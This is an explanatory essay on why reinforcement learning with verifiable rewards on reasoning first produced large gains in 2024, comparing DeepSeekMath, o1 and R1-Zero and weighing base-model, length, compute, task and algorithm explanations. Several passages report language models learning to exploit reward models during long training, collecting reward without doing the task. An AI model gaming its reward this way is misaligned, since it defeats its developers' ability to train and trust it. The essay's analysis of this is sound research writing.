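# Why reinforcement learning on reasoning began to work only in 2024

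## What changed in 2024, and five explanations for it

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Between 2021 and early 2024, several research groups used it on language models, rewarding them for correct answers to mathematics problems, and got modest gains. Then the American company OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. Both companies had used much the same idea and reported far larger gains.

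People still disagree about why reinforcement learning on reasoning began to work in 2024 and not two or three years earlier. The answer affects where forecasters should look for signs of the next jump. If weak starting models caused the delay, forecasters should watch the starting models. If the cause was a lack of computing power or suitable problems, they should watch computing power or the supply of problems instead.

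### The training loop

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not been trained to follow instructions or earn rewards. All later training is called post-training. It includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and is updated according to their scores.

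A model can also write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. Each token it writes becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next one, so writing out steps lets it build on partial results.

The training discussed here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether each answer is correct. *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on post-training, reduces it to a cycle of sampling several answers to each question and adjusting the model towards the correct ones. One of its example questions is to find the sum of all prime numbers below 20, which is 77.

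Suppose a model writes four answers to this question. One is correct. Another counts 1 as a prime and gets 78, a third omits 19 and gets 58, and the last counts 9 as a prime and gets 86. A short program, the verifier, extracts the four final numbers, compares them with 77 and returns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the average reward, 0.25, from each leaves +0.75 for the correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens of the correct answer become slightly more likely and those of the wrong answers slightly less likely. The reward applies to the whole answer and doesn't identify specific mistakes, such as counting 1 as a prime. Over many problems and many rounds, the habits that lead to correct answers accumulate.

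Each sampled answer is called a rollout, and the model's success rate on a problem, p, is the probability that a rollout is correct. In the example, p looks like about a quarter. If p were one in ten thousand, all four rewards would almost certainly be 0, the subtraction would leave four zeros, and the model would learn nothing from the question.

Benchmarks usually report pass@1, which is accuracy with one answer per problem. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, since all k answers fail with probability (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10%, a pass@10 of about 65%, and a pass@64 above 99%. If training then raises p to 0.9, pass@1 rises by 80 percentage points, while pass@64 hardly changes because it was already near 100%.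 Researchers call this change sharpening, meaning that training makes the model more likely to reach an answer it could already reach.

### Before and after

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, February 2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained at DeepSeek before the change. The base model scored 36.2% on MATH, a collection of competition-level problems. Supervised fine-tuning raised the score to 46.8%, and reinforcement learning then added about five points, for 51.7%. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2%.

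To find out what had improved, Shao and colleagues sampled many answers per problem before and after reinforcement learning. The majority answer was right more often afterwards, but pass@k had not risen. They concluded that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, without adding to its fundamental abilities. On this account, the five-point gain on MATH was only sharpening.

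Seven months later, OpenAI announced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). On the 2024 AIME exams, which have 15 questions each and are meant for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one answer each. The text of the announcement gives 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's existing general model, while the appendix lists 9.3% for single answers and 13.4% for the most common answer among 64. o1's score was more than five times any of these figures. OpenAI attributed the improvement to large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought but did not give the training recipe.

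*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes both the R1 product, whose training mixed supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and an experiment called R1-Zero, which skipped supervised fine-tuning. R1-Zero started from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base and trained with reinforcement learning for 10,400 steps. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, about 5.3 million in all, and fixed rules scored each answer for correctness and format. Its pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

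Comparing a gain of five points with one of sixty-two overstates the change, because Shao and colleagues began reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning had already added ten points, whereas R1-Zero began from an untouched base model. A fairer comparison for R1-Zero is DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.2% on the same AIME, 39 points below R1-Zero, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025).

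The size of the jump also depends on the test. On MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, DeepSeek-V3 scored 90.2% and R1-Zero 95.9%. That difference of under six points is barely more than Shao and colleagues had gained on MATH. The share of errors removed is a steadier measure. Reinforcement learning by Shao and colleagues in February 2024 removed about 9% of their model's errors on MATH, while R1-Zero made 58% fewer errors than DeepSeek-V3 on MATH-500 and 64% fewer on the AIME. The jump therefore survives these corrections, though it is smaller than the headlines suggest.

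### What "began to work" means

Reinforcement learning on reasoning had some success before 2024. Lambert traces earlier attempts through 2022 and 2023, including STaR (the "self-taught reasoner"), which trained a model on whichever of its own chains of thought had led to correct answers. He thinks the earlier methods either did not scale as far as DeepSeek's or improved mathematics and code but worsened the model's general performance. He also notes that updating a model according to whether its answer is correct is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning.

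The gains were larger than before and carried over to harder unseen problems. Earlier gains had also carried over to some extent. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on CMATH, a Chinese school-mathematics test absent from the reinforcement learning data, from 84.6% to 88.8%. But R1 solved 75% of the 15 problems on the 2025 AIME, where human participants averaged 6.2 problems and GPT-4o solved 2. Because the exam appeared only after R1 was trained, leaked test questions cannot easily explain its score.

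The third novelty was that accuracy kept improving with more reinforcement learning. OpenAI plotted o1's AIME accuracy against the computing power used for this training and found a steady rise. The compute axis is logarithmic, so each further step in accuracy took a multiple of the previous compute. Accuracy also rose with the time o1 spent on each answer.

Performance rose sharply on problems with checkable answers, above all in mathematics, but the gains did not extend to every task. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, tested the new OpenAI model and found only modest scores compared with its results on the AIME and in programming contests. R1-Zero followed explicit instructions less reliably than its base model (46.6% against 58.6% on a standard test). On a code-editing benchmark, it scored 12.2%, compared with 49.6% for DeepSeek-V3.

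We also can't tell from the publication dates when the training first worked. OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 without saying when its researchers first saw large gains, so that is only the latest possible date. A further clue comes from the DeepSeek-AI Team, which ran about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematical model released in August 2024. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version. The team chose Qwen2-Math-7B because it predated o1 and so could not have learned from reasoning text written by o1-style models, but the team didn't make clear whether the experiment also predated o1. The timing matters because if OpenAI had already succeeded in private a year earlier, an ingredient that appeared in the summer of 2024 could not explain that success.

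### Five explanations

The base-model explanation is that pretraining had to improve first. By 2024, base models had learned from enough mathematics, code and worked reasoning to produce correct answers often enough for reinforcement learning to work. Mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on selected data of this kind, may be part of the reason. DeepSeek-V3-Base solved nearly one in six AIME problems before any reinforcement learning, while DeepSeek's earlier attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters made no progress on that exam. Lambert also interprets the evidence as showing that this training became viable only with the leading models from about 2024 onwards. However, the result on Qwen2-Math-7B suggests that any threshold doesn't depend on size alone.

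The length explanation is that reinforcement learning on reasoning began to work once models could write long enough answers. Every training run sets a generation budget, the maximum number of tokens per answer, and a model with a small budget has no room to check a result, notice a mistake and try another route. Shao and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens. Guo and colleagues allowed R1-Zero 32,768 and doubled the limit at step 8,200, when both its accuracy and the length of its answers jumped. On 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, R1 used 8,793 thinking tokens on average and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7%.

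Another possible explanation is compute: nobody had trained for long enough. On this view, the method had always worked and its gains grew steadily with computing power, but earlier groups stopped while the gains were still small. The main reasons to take this seriously are OpenAI's plot of accuracy against training compute and the length of the R1-Zero run.

Others offer the task explanation, that the change came from the problems and the scoring. A model learns from rewards only if the problems are hard enough to leave room for improvement and the verifier is hard to fool. Shao and colleagues scored answers with a reward model, a trained network that estimates quality. Guo and colleagues chose not to use one for reasoning problems, because they had seen models exploit reward models in long training runs, collecting reward without doing the task. They used mathematics problems with a definite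 final answer to compare with a reference, and left out proofs because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct.

According to the algorithm explanation, reinforcement learning on reasoning began to work because of a better method for turning rewards into changes in the model. For years the standard method was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward from a partial answer. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops that network and uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same question, as in the example with the primes. This saves memory and removes a part that is hard to train when answers run to thousands of tokens. DeepSeek used GRPO for R1, but Shao and colleagues had already introduced it in *DeepSeekMath*. It raised scores by only five points there, so the algorithm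 alone cannot have been enough.

### Why the explanations are hard to separate

*DeepSeekMath* and R1-Zero are about the closest comparison in the public record. The same company produced both and published them eleven months apart. Several researchers worked on both, but nearly everything else changed between them.

| | *DeepSeekMath* (February 2024) | R1-Zero (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7 billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning | 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token; base model |
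| Generation budget | 1,024 tokens | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Problems | School and competition mathematics | Mathematics, programming and logic |
| Reward | Trained reward model | Fixed rules |
| Algorithm | GRPO | GRPO |

Only the algorithm stayed the same, though its settings changed. Guo and colleagues cut the penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model to a fortieth of its earlier strength. The other changes are also linked. Generating an answer 32 times as long, from a model with five times as many active parameters, takes far more compute, so the length and base-model explanations both involve an increase in compute.

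The ingredients may have worked only in combination, in which case there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them, even with better records. DeepSeek's small models, for example, tended to repeat themselves when they wrote longer answers, so a larger budget helped them little. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a better base model alone would have added 5 points, a larger budget alone 5, and the two together 60. Removing either one would then lose 55 of the 60 points, so each would look like nearly the whole cause. The questions of which ingredients were necessary, and which of those arrived last, can still have definite answers.

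Dates are most useful for ruling out explanations. If an ingredient was in common use for years while results stayed modest, its arrival cannot by itself explain the timing, though it may still have been necessary. Dates are much less useful for separating ingredients that arrived within months of one another. The developers know about failed runs, which outsiders rarely do, but they choose what to publish, and the failed and successful runs they compare usually differ in several ways at once. Mathematical analysis can show how the success rate, the number of rollouts and errors in the reward combine, and whether to expect a sudden threshold or a gradual rise, but its conclusions are only as reliable as its assumptions about how models learn.

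Controlled experiments, which change one ingredient and hold the rest fixed, come closest to establishing a cause. But experiments that start from a model released in 2024 or later also benefit from whatever pretraining had achieved by then. Even if an algorithm that uses little compute or a small set of problems works very well on such a model, it remains unclear whether the same method could have helped a model from 2022 at all.

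## When each ingredient became available

Two of the five explanations fit the timing poorly, because researchers had suitable learning algorithms decades before o1 and suitable problems about three years before it.

### Algorithms and problems came early

*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) presented REINFORCE, a family of rules for training a neural network from rewards alone. Williams showed that these rules change the network's weights along the gradient of expected reward, the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. Algorithms that work this way are called policy-gradient methods. The update in the primes example is a form of REINFORCE.

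Standard policy-gradient methods use each sample for only one update. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which makes several passes over each batch of samples. In tests on simulated robots and Atari games, PPO did better than other policy-gradient methods. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an overview of the field, quotes OpenAI as saying that PPO had become its default algorithm. OpenAI therefore had a standard, well-tested method about six years before it announced o1.

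GRPO turned out to be unnecessary, though it is harder to rule out by date because DeepSeek published it only seven months before o1. Lambert's lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models* describes Open-Reasoner-Zero, a February 2025 public replication of R1-Zero's approach that used ordinary PPO and simple rule-based rewards.

A weaker form of the algorithm explanation is still possible. Engineers may have learned over many small steps how to keep a long run stable, and a table of first dates would not show that. Lambert (2026) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that instability has been the main limit on the adoption of reinforcement learning for as long as the field has existed. In some runs the model never learns anything, and others crash halfway. He thinks the recent success shows that developers can now solve this problem, and he points to several free software packages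 that make such training easier to set up.

Suitable sets of problems appeared in 2021. In March, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* introduced 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty. Each has a single correct answer once a program has put it into a standard form, so a computer can mark it by exact match, which is enough for a verifier. In October, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) added GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level word problems.

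Cobbe and colleagues, including John Schulman, first author on the PPO paper, worked at OpenAI. So by late 2021 the company had the algorithm, the problems and at least one researcher who knew both well. The team had a language model write many solutions to each problem and trained a second model, called a verifier, to pick the best one. This made the final answers more accurate, but the team did not use the verifier's scores as rewards to train the language model.

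In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that even the largest models did poorly on the school-level word problems in GSM8K, so the models still had plenty to learn from them. GSM8K was no longer hard by 2024, when the largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's report on a family of openly released models, scored 96.8% on it and 73.8% on MATH. The task explanation therefore can't be defended by saying that these problems were too easy and reinforcement learning had to wait for harder ones. A shortage of hard problems could have held back a strong model in 2024, but not the models of 2021 or 2022.

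The number of training problems also didn't grow much. Shao and colleagues trained on about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH in early 2024. Open-Reasoner-Zero used 129,000 in March 2025, according to Lambert. The later problems may well have been better chosen, and dates can't rule out that this had an effect.

### Strong base models came late, at least in the open

In February 2024, Shao and colleagues compared models on MATH. Mistral 7B, a general-purpose base model released in 2023, scored 14.3%. Llemma 34B, a 2023 model with extra mathematical training, scored 25.3%. The group's own 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeekMath-Base, scored 36.2%.

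Much of that improvement came from the choice of training text. In the winter of 2023–24, Shao and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter coding model that scored 12.5% and trained it on another 500 billion tokens, 56% of them from mathematical web pages filtered from a huge crawl of the internet. This raised the score by about 24 points, more than the later supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning combined.

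Meta made a similar change on a larger scale. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the company trained its largest model on 15.6 trillion tokens, compared with 1.8 trillion for the previous generation, and used almost 50 times the computing power. About a quarter of the tokens were mathematics and reasoning, and another 17% were code. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published five months later and within weeks of R1's release, describes the base model that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. DeepSeek reported that this model was much better at mathematics than Meta's largest base model, and better overall than the 72-billion-parameter base model in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series.

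Small models improved as well. After post-training, Mistral 7B scored 13.0% on MATH, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.9% in July 2024. By September, *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) reported 83.6% for a specialised model with 7 billion parameters. These figures include the effects of each developer's post-training, so they overstate the strength of the base models. They are also imprecise. Meta reported the 51.9% for Llama, but the Qwen researchers measured 47.2% for the same model. The 4.7-point difference is about as large as the whole gain Shao and colleagues got from reinforcement learning.

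Private companies had strong models earlier. Google's Minerva, from 2022, scored 33.6% on MATH with 540 billion parameters, only a little below DeepSeekMath-Base. Google therefore had a base model at about that level two years before o1. Either a jump like o1's requires a stronger base model, or Google lacked something else, or nobody there tried. Shao and colleagues started from a model that scored in the thirties and gained little, which is a reason to doubt that such a score is sufficient. But they capped the model's answers at 1,024 tokens, so their result doesn't settle the question.

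### Long answers were possible before they were cheap

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once, counting both the question and the answer. The window therefore caps the length of a chain of thought. Lambert calls long-context models a prerequisite for advanced reasoning.

In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4* announced a model with a standard context window of 8,192 tokens and a 32,768-token version for some customers. The larger window happens to match the token budget DeepSeek later set for most of the R1-Zero run. Open models took longer to get long windows. Meta's Llama 3 models of April 2024 lacked one, but the 3.1 versions of July 2024 could handle 128,000 tokens. Meta had trained them mainly on sequences of about 8,000 tokens and lengthened the window in a later stage of pretraining.

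A model with a large context window may be able to read a 50-page document without being able to write 50 pages of coherent mathematics. OpenAI said in 2023 that it was still improving GPT-4's quality on long contexts. So these dates show when a long chain of thought became technically possible, but models may have learned to use that length later.

Cost was another obstacle. OpenAI charged 12 cents per 1,000 generated tokens for the version with the large window, and Microsoft's *Introducing GPT-4 in Azure OpenAI Service* lists the same price for its cloud customers. If R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts had averaged 8,000 tokens each, an illustrative figure, they would have cost about $5 million at that price. OpenAI's own costs were presumably lower. A leading company could probably have paid for such a run in 2023, but most university groups could not.

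Most of the computing power in this kind of training goes into generating answers. For Olmo 3, a reasoning model whose developers published the full training process, generating answers took 5 to 14 times as much compute as updating the model, according to Lambert. The processors that updated the model sat idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for answers. Large training runs therefore became practical at about the time that generating long answers did.

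### The size of the runs

Large runs are the hardest ingredient to assign a date to, because companies choose whether to disclose the size of a run. OpenAI has not disclosed it for o1, but the two DeepSeek runs can at least be compared with each other.

Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question. One pass through their 144,000 questions would have produced about 9.2 million answers, compared with R1-Zero's 5.3 million. Limited to 1,024 tokens each, those answers could contain at most 9.4 billion tokens. R1-Zero's limits allowed about 211 billion, some 22 times as many, and its model used five times as many parameters for each token. At those limits, generating R1-Zero's answers would have taken about 120 times as much computation. The true ratio depends on the average length of the answers and could be much lower.

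Whatever the exact difference, the later run was bigger because its answers were longer and its model was larger, not because it used more attempts.

Training runs also kept growing outside the large companies. Lambert reports that the Olmo developers finished their 3.1 Think model in late 2025 with a run of nearly four weeks on 220 GPUs, or a little under 150,000 GPU-hours.

### The dates side by side

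Each ingredient existed by the date in the table, but it may have appeared earlier in unpublished or less well-known work.

| Ingredient | Available by | Example | Time before o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-gradient algorithm | 1992 | REINFORCE, from Williams | About 32 years |
| PPO | July 2017 | Schulman and colleagues | 7 years |
| Checkable competition problems | March 2021 | MATH | 3½ years |
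| Checkable school problems | October 2021 | GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues | 3 years |
| Private base model above 30% on MATH | 2022 | Minerva 540B, 33.6% | About 2 years |
| Private model with a window of 32,768 tokens | March 2023 | GPT-4 | 18 months |
| GRPO | February 2024 | Shao and colleagues | 7 months |
| Open base model above 30% on MATH | February 2024 | DeepSeekMath-Base, 36.2% | 7 months |
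| Open model with a window of 128,000 tokens | July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | 2 months |
| Large run of disclosed size | January 2025 | R1-Zero, 5.3 million answers | 4 months after |

Outside the leading companies, strong base models, long context windows and a large documented run all became available between February 2024 and January 2025. Those dates are too close together to show which of the three mattered most. The task explanation and the basic form of the algorithm explanation are less plausible, because researchers had those ingredients for years without a jump in performance.

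OpenAI, by contrast, had GPT-4 with a context window of 32,768 tokens 18 months before it announced o1. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 scored 64.5% on MATH by Meta's measurement, well above the 46.8% that Shao and colleagues' model scored before reinforcement learning. Perhaps OpenAI still needed a better base model, more computing power, or most of those 18 months to make the training stable. Much of the delay may also have had nothing to do with missing ingredients.

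### Were the laboratories simply busy with something else?

A competing explanation to all five is that the method could have worked earlier, but few people seriously tried it. On this account, laboratories spent 2022 and 2023 on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. This made chatbots pleasant and useful. OpenAI then privately got reinforcement learning to work on reasoning, and the other laboratories followed once o1 showed it was possible.

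Developers' statements from the time fit this account fairly well. In the GPT-4 announcement, OpenAI said that the model's abilities seemed to come mainly from pretraining, and that RLHF did not improve its exam results and, without special effort, made them worse. A reader in 2023 could easily have concluded that better mathematics would come from pretraining rather than from reinforcement learning, which was for shaping how a model behaves. Lambert recalls that after the success of ChatGPT, much of the interest in post-training in early 2023 was in RLHF.

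Meta is the clearest case of a company that had the means to do reinforcement learning on reasoning but used other methods. By July 2024 it had a base model with 405 billion parameters, a context window of 128,000 tokens, the public problem sets and enormous computing power. For post-training, it combined supervised fine-tuning with rejection sampling and direct preference optimization. Rejection sampling keeps the best of several sampled answers as training examples, and direct preference optimization learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a reinforcement learning loop. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains that more complex reinforcement learning algorithms tend to be "less stable and harder to scale".

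However, Meta's researchers had considered reinforcement learning and judged it a poor bet, so "attention" is a loose word for what was missing. They seem to have held a belief that was mistaken, or that had been correct until shortly before. o1 was strong evidence against that belief, which would explain why other groups changed course so quickly.

Other labs followed quickly. Lambert dates both R1 and Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from another Chinese company, to 20 January 2025, 130 days after the o1 announcement. OpenAI had not published its method, so the other labs may have needed little more than the knowledge that some method worked. Open-Reasoner-Zero appeared 29 days after R1. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* reported results in March 2025 from an effort to scale up reinforcement learning that had begun only at the end of December 2024. One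 of its models, with just 1.5 billion parameters, was first trained to imitate answers from a stronger model, and further reinforcement learning brought it to 39% on the 2024 AIME. By mid-June 2025, Lambert could list 15 notable technical reports on reasoning models.

Fast copying shows that many groups had everything they needed by the end of 2024, which the table already suggests, but not that they had it all in 2022. DeepSeek's timing is also ambiguous. R1 came four months after o1 but within weeks of the report on DeepSeek-V3, so the company may have been waiting either for proof that the method worked or for a better base model.

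The main evidence against the attention account is that some researchers were already trying before 2024. STaR and a related method called TRICE rewarded correct answers in 2022 and 2023, and *WizardMath* applied reinforcement learning to mathematics in August 2023. Shao and colleagues were clearly interested, since they collected 120 billion tokens of mathematical text and devised a new algorithm, but they gained only five points on MATH. If inattention had been the only obstacle, their results should have been closer to R1-Zero's.

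Someone who favours the attention account can reply that these efforts were small, and that a five-point gain would not have persuaded anyone to train a large model for thousands of steps with tens of thousands of tokens per answer. This is plausible, but it implies that the earlier work did lack scale, long answers or a stronger model, and that nobody supplied what was missing because they lacked confidence. The attention account would then explain why the ingredients were not combined sooner, but one of the original explanations would still be needed to show which of them mattered.

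Press reports in November 2023 hinted that OpenAI had made a breakthrough in mathematics. If they were right, OpenAI did not need GRPO or any of the open models of 2024, and its timing depended on when its own models and computing power became available. It has never published most of those dates. At the other laboratories, lack of attention to the method probably explains some months of delay. It would explain years only if a base model from 2022 could have made similar gains with the same training.

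## What the developers say made the difference

The developers saw failed runs as well as successful ones, so they are better placed than outsiders to judge what made the difference. DeepSeek has published the most about its failures. OpenAI has disclosed much less, but one of its researchers has since written about why he thinks the approach succeeded.

### DeepSeek's small models

According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on two smaller models. One was a dense model with 7 billion parameters, and the other was a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Neither made meaningful progress on the AIME. The team then saw substantial gains with larger models: a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series, an earlier DeepSeek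 model with 230 billion, and finally DeepSeek-V3-Base, with 671 billion. It concluded that reinforcement learning on a base model depends heavily on the model's capacity, and advised other researchers to test the method on large models.

This is the most direct testimony for the base-model explanation, because one team saw broadly the same method fail and then succeed. But the models differed in more than size. The 32-billion-parameter model, for instance, came from another company, which chose its own training text. The team's account of the failures also gives no scores, step counts or token limits, so it is hard to know how thoroughly the team tried the method on the small models.

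The choice of exam also matters. The team mainly used the AIME to measure progress during development, but a model that solves almost none of its problems can get better at easier mathematics without its AIME score rising. The run in which Shao and colleagues gained five points on MATH might also have looked like a failure if judged by the AIME alone.

The team's success with Qwen2-Math-7B is hard to reconcile with its advice. The gain carried over to the 2025 AIME, which did not exist when Alibaba released the base model. The trained model scored 18.1% on it, compared with 4.6% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. So 7 billion parameters are enough for a real gain, at least in a model already trained on a lot of mathematics.

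The DeepSeek-AI Team reported three runs of similar length that applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model:

| Base model | Parameters | Training steps | 2024 AIME afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 7 billion | About 10,000 | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | Over 10,000 | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 671 billion (37 billion active) | 10,400 | 77.9% |

The scores rise with model size, but three models with different training histories can't show how much of the rise is due to size. The smallest model made about 16% fewer errors than its instruction-tuned counterpart, a much smaller reduction than R1-Zero's 64%. Smaller models therefore seem to gain less, rather than gaining nothing below some minimum size.

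Small models can also learn long reasoning by imitation. DeepSeek trained several open models on 800,000 examples produced with R1, a process called distillation, without further reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 55.5% on the 2024 AIME this way, and one with 1.5 billion parameters reached 28.9%, about three times GPT-4o's score. A network of that size can therefore carry out long chains of reasoning but has more trouble discovering them by trial and error. The same was true at 32 billion parameters, where imitation brought a Qwen model to 72.6% and reinforcement learning alone brought one to 47.0%.

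Later successes further weaken the claim about size. In *Lecture 5*, Lambert points to MiMo-7B-RL, which the Chinese company Xiaomi released in April 2025. With 7 billion parameters, it beat o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller version of o1, on both the AIME and a programming benchmark. Xiaomi had planned for this from the start, pretraining the model on 25 trillion tokens and adjusting the data mixture in three stages to favour reasoning. DeepSeek-V3-Base, with almost a hundred times as many parameters, was pretrained on only 14.8 trillion. Lambert concludes that the share of mathematics and code in the later stages of pretraining limits how far reinforcement learning can go.

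So DeepSeek's failures are evidence about the small models it had at the time, not about small models in general. Insufficient size also seems unlikely to have been the obstacle, since Google's Minerva already had 540 billion parameters in 2022. The base-model explanation is more convincing as a claim about what models had learned by 2024 than as one about their size.

### What the base model had read

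DeepSeek says it trained its largest base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add text generated by other models. But it acknowledges that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. The training text also included a lot of mathematics and code, so the model had seen many examples of worked reasoning. DeepSeek thinks this is why the model could produce plausible candidate answers, from which reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen the good ones.

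This suggests another version of the base-model explanation for the timing, in which base models improved because the text on the web had changed. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people began posting its answers online, and many of those answers set out their steps. Companies that later collected web pages for pretraining picked up these answers too. Their base models became more likely to continue a mathematics question with a worked solution, which gave reinforcement learning more correct answers to reward. A developer in early 2022 could not have obtained this text, because hardly any of it existed. If so, the date of the web pages may matter as much as the size of the model or the developer's skill.

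The problem with this account is that, according to the DeepSeek team, models such as GPT-4o usually give a solution directly and rarely check their work or go back to try another approach. Web pages containing their answers could teach a base model to write out steps, but would include few examples of noticing a mistake halfway through and starting again. Answers from o1 might have supplied such examples to DeepSeek-V3, which came out three months later. But Qwen2-Math-7B came out before o1 and improved anyway, so text from reasoning models can't have been essential.

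A good test would be to train two base models that differ only in the dates of the web pages they are trained on, and then give both the same reinforcement learning. DeepSeek has released R1's parameters but not its training text, so outsiders can't count how many of OpenAI's answers that text contains, or check the company's statement that it did not add such answers on purpose.

### Rewards that survive long training

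In August 2024, a month before o1 came out, Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had by then left the company, argued that nobody had yet convincingly shown real reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale. In the passage, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Karpathy said he thought the difficulty lay in the reward. He called the reward model used in RLHF "just a vibe check", because it predicts what human raters tend to like, not whether an answer solves the problem. If training goes on for too long, the language model learns to game the reward model. Judging objectively whether a summary of an article is good is much harder than determining who won a board game.

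Most people who explained the timing did so after o1, when they already knew what had worked. Karpathy diagnosed the obstacle before o1, and his later explanation matches that diagnosis. In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (December 2025), he argued that supervised fine-tuning and RLHF had always been short stages that used little computing power. Verifiable rewards are hard to game, so developers could keep training against them for much longer.

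Karpathy added that this training bought a lot of ability per dollar, so companies gave it computing power they had meant for pretraining. He described most of the progress of 2025 as the laboratories working through an "overhang", meaning improvements that were within reach but nobody had yet paid for. Models stayed about the same size, while their reinforcement learning runs became much longer. His account combines the task and compute explanations, because reliable rewards made it worthwhile to spend more on training.

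The DeepSeek-AI Team also stressed that R1-Zero's success depended heavily on how reliable the reward was. It found that answers could be scored reliably by fixed rules or by a language model that compared each one with a known correct answer. The language model worked well when the correct answer was a phrase or a sentence, but poorly for long writing, where people can reasonably disagree about what counts as correct.

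By 2021, developers already had problems that a program could mark, so if reliable rewards had been all that was missing, the jump should have come soon after. However, the benefit of a reliable reward may show only in long runs. A flawed reward model does little damage over a few hundred steps, because the language model hasn't yet learned to exploit its weaknesses. Researchers who could do only short runs would have had little reason to replace the reward model. Karpathy's account therefore plausibly explains how the gains grew so large in 2025, but not why no company began longer runs sooner.

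### Methods that DeepSeek dropped

DeepSeek also tried more elaborate methods and gave them up. One was the process reward model, which scores each step of a solution as well as the final answer. In the example with the primes, it would give a low score to the step that counts 1 as a prime, which a reward for the whole answer can't do.

The DeepSeek-AI Team ran into three difficulties with process reward models. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. It is also hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labelling may be unreliable and human labelling is too slow to do at scale. Finally, the language model learns to exploit the reward model, so the developers have to retrain it, which takes extra resources. The team found the method useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but not useful enough to justify the additional computation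 during large-scale training.

The other method was Monte Carlo tree search, which the team borrowed from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, programs that reached superhuman strength at board games. The team had the model divide its answers into marked steps. A second network, the value model, estimated how promising each partial solution was and steered the search towards the better ones. The team then trained both networks on the solutions the search found and repeated the process.

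The search ran into trouble because a language model can continue a sentence in vastly more ways than a player can continue a game of chess. When the team limited how far the search could branch from any one point, it tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. It also depended on the value model, which was hard to train well enough to judge partial answers. Without better judgements, repeating the cycle brought little improvement.

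The team cautioned that either method might still be able to produce a good reasoning model, but its failures with both suggest one reason for the delay. If other laboratories also expected progress from scoring or searching through reasoning steps, they may have spent 2023 on methods that were harder to scale than checking final answers. Researchers had been working on process rewards since at least 2022, and Shao and colleagues had tried them in *DeepSeekMath*.

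That expectation may have been reasonable at the time. Process rewards can credit a weak model for a good first step even if it almost never solves a whole problem. They would therefore have looked most attractive when base models were weak, and better base models would have removed much of the need for them.

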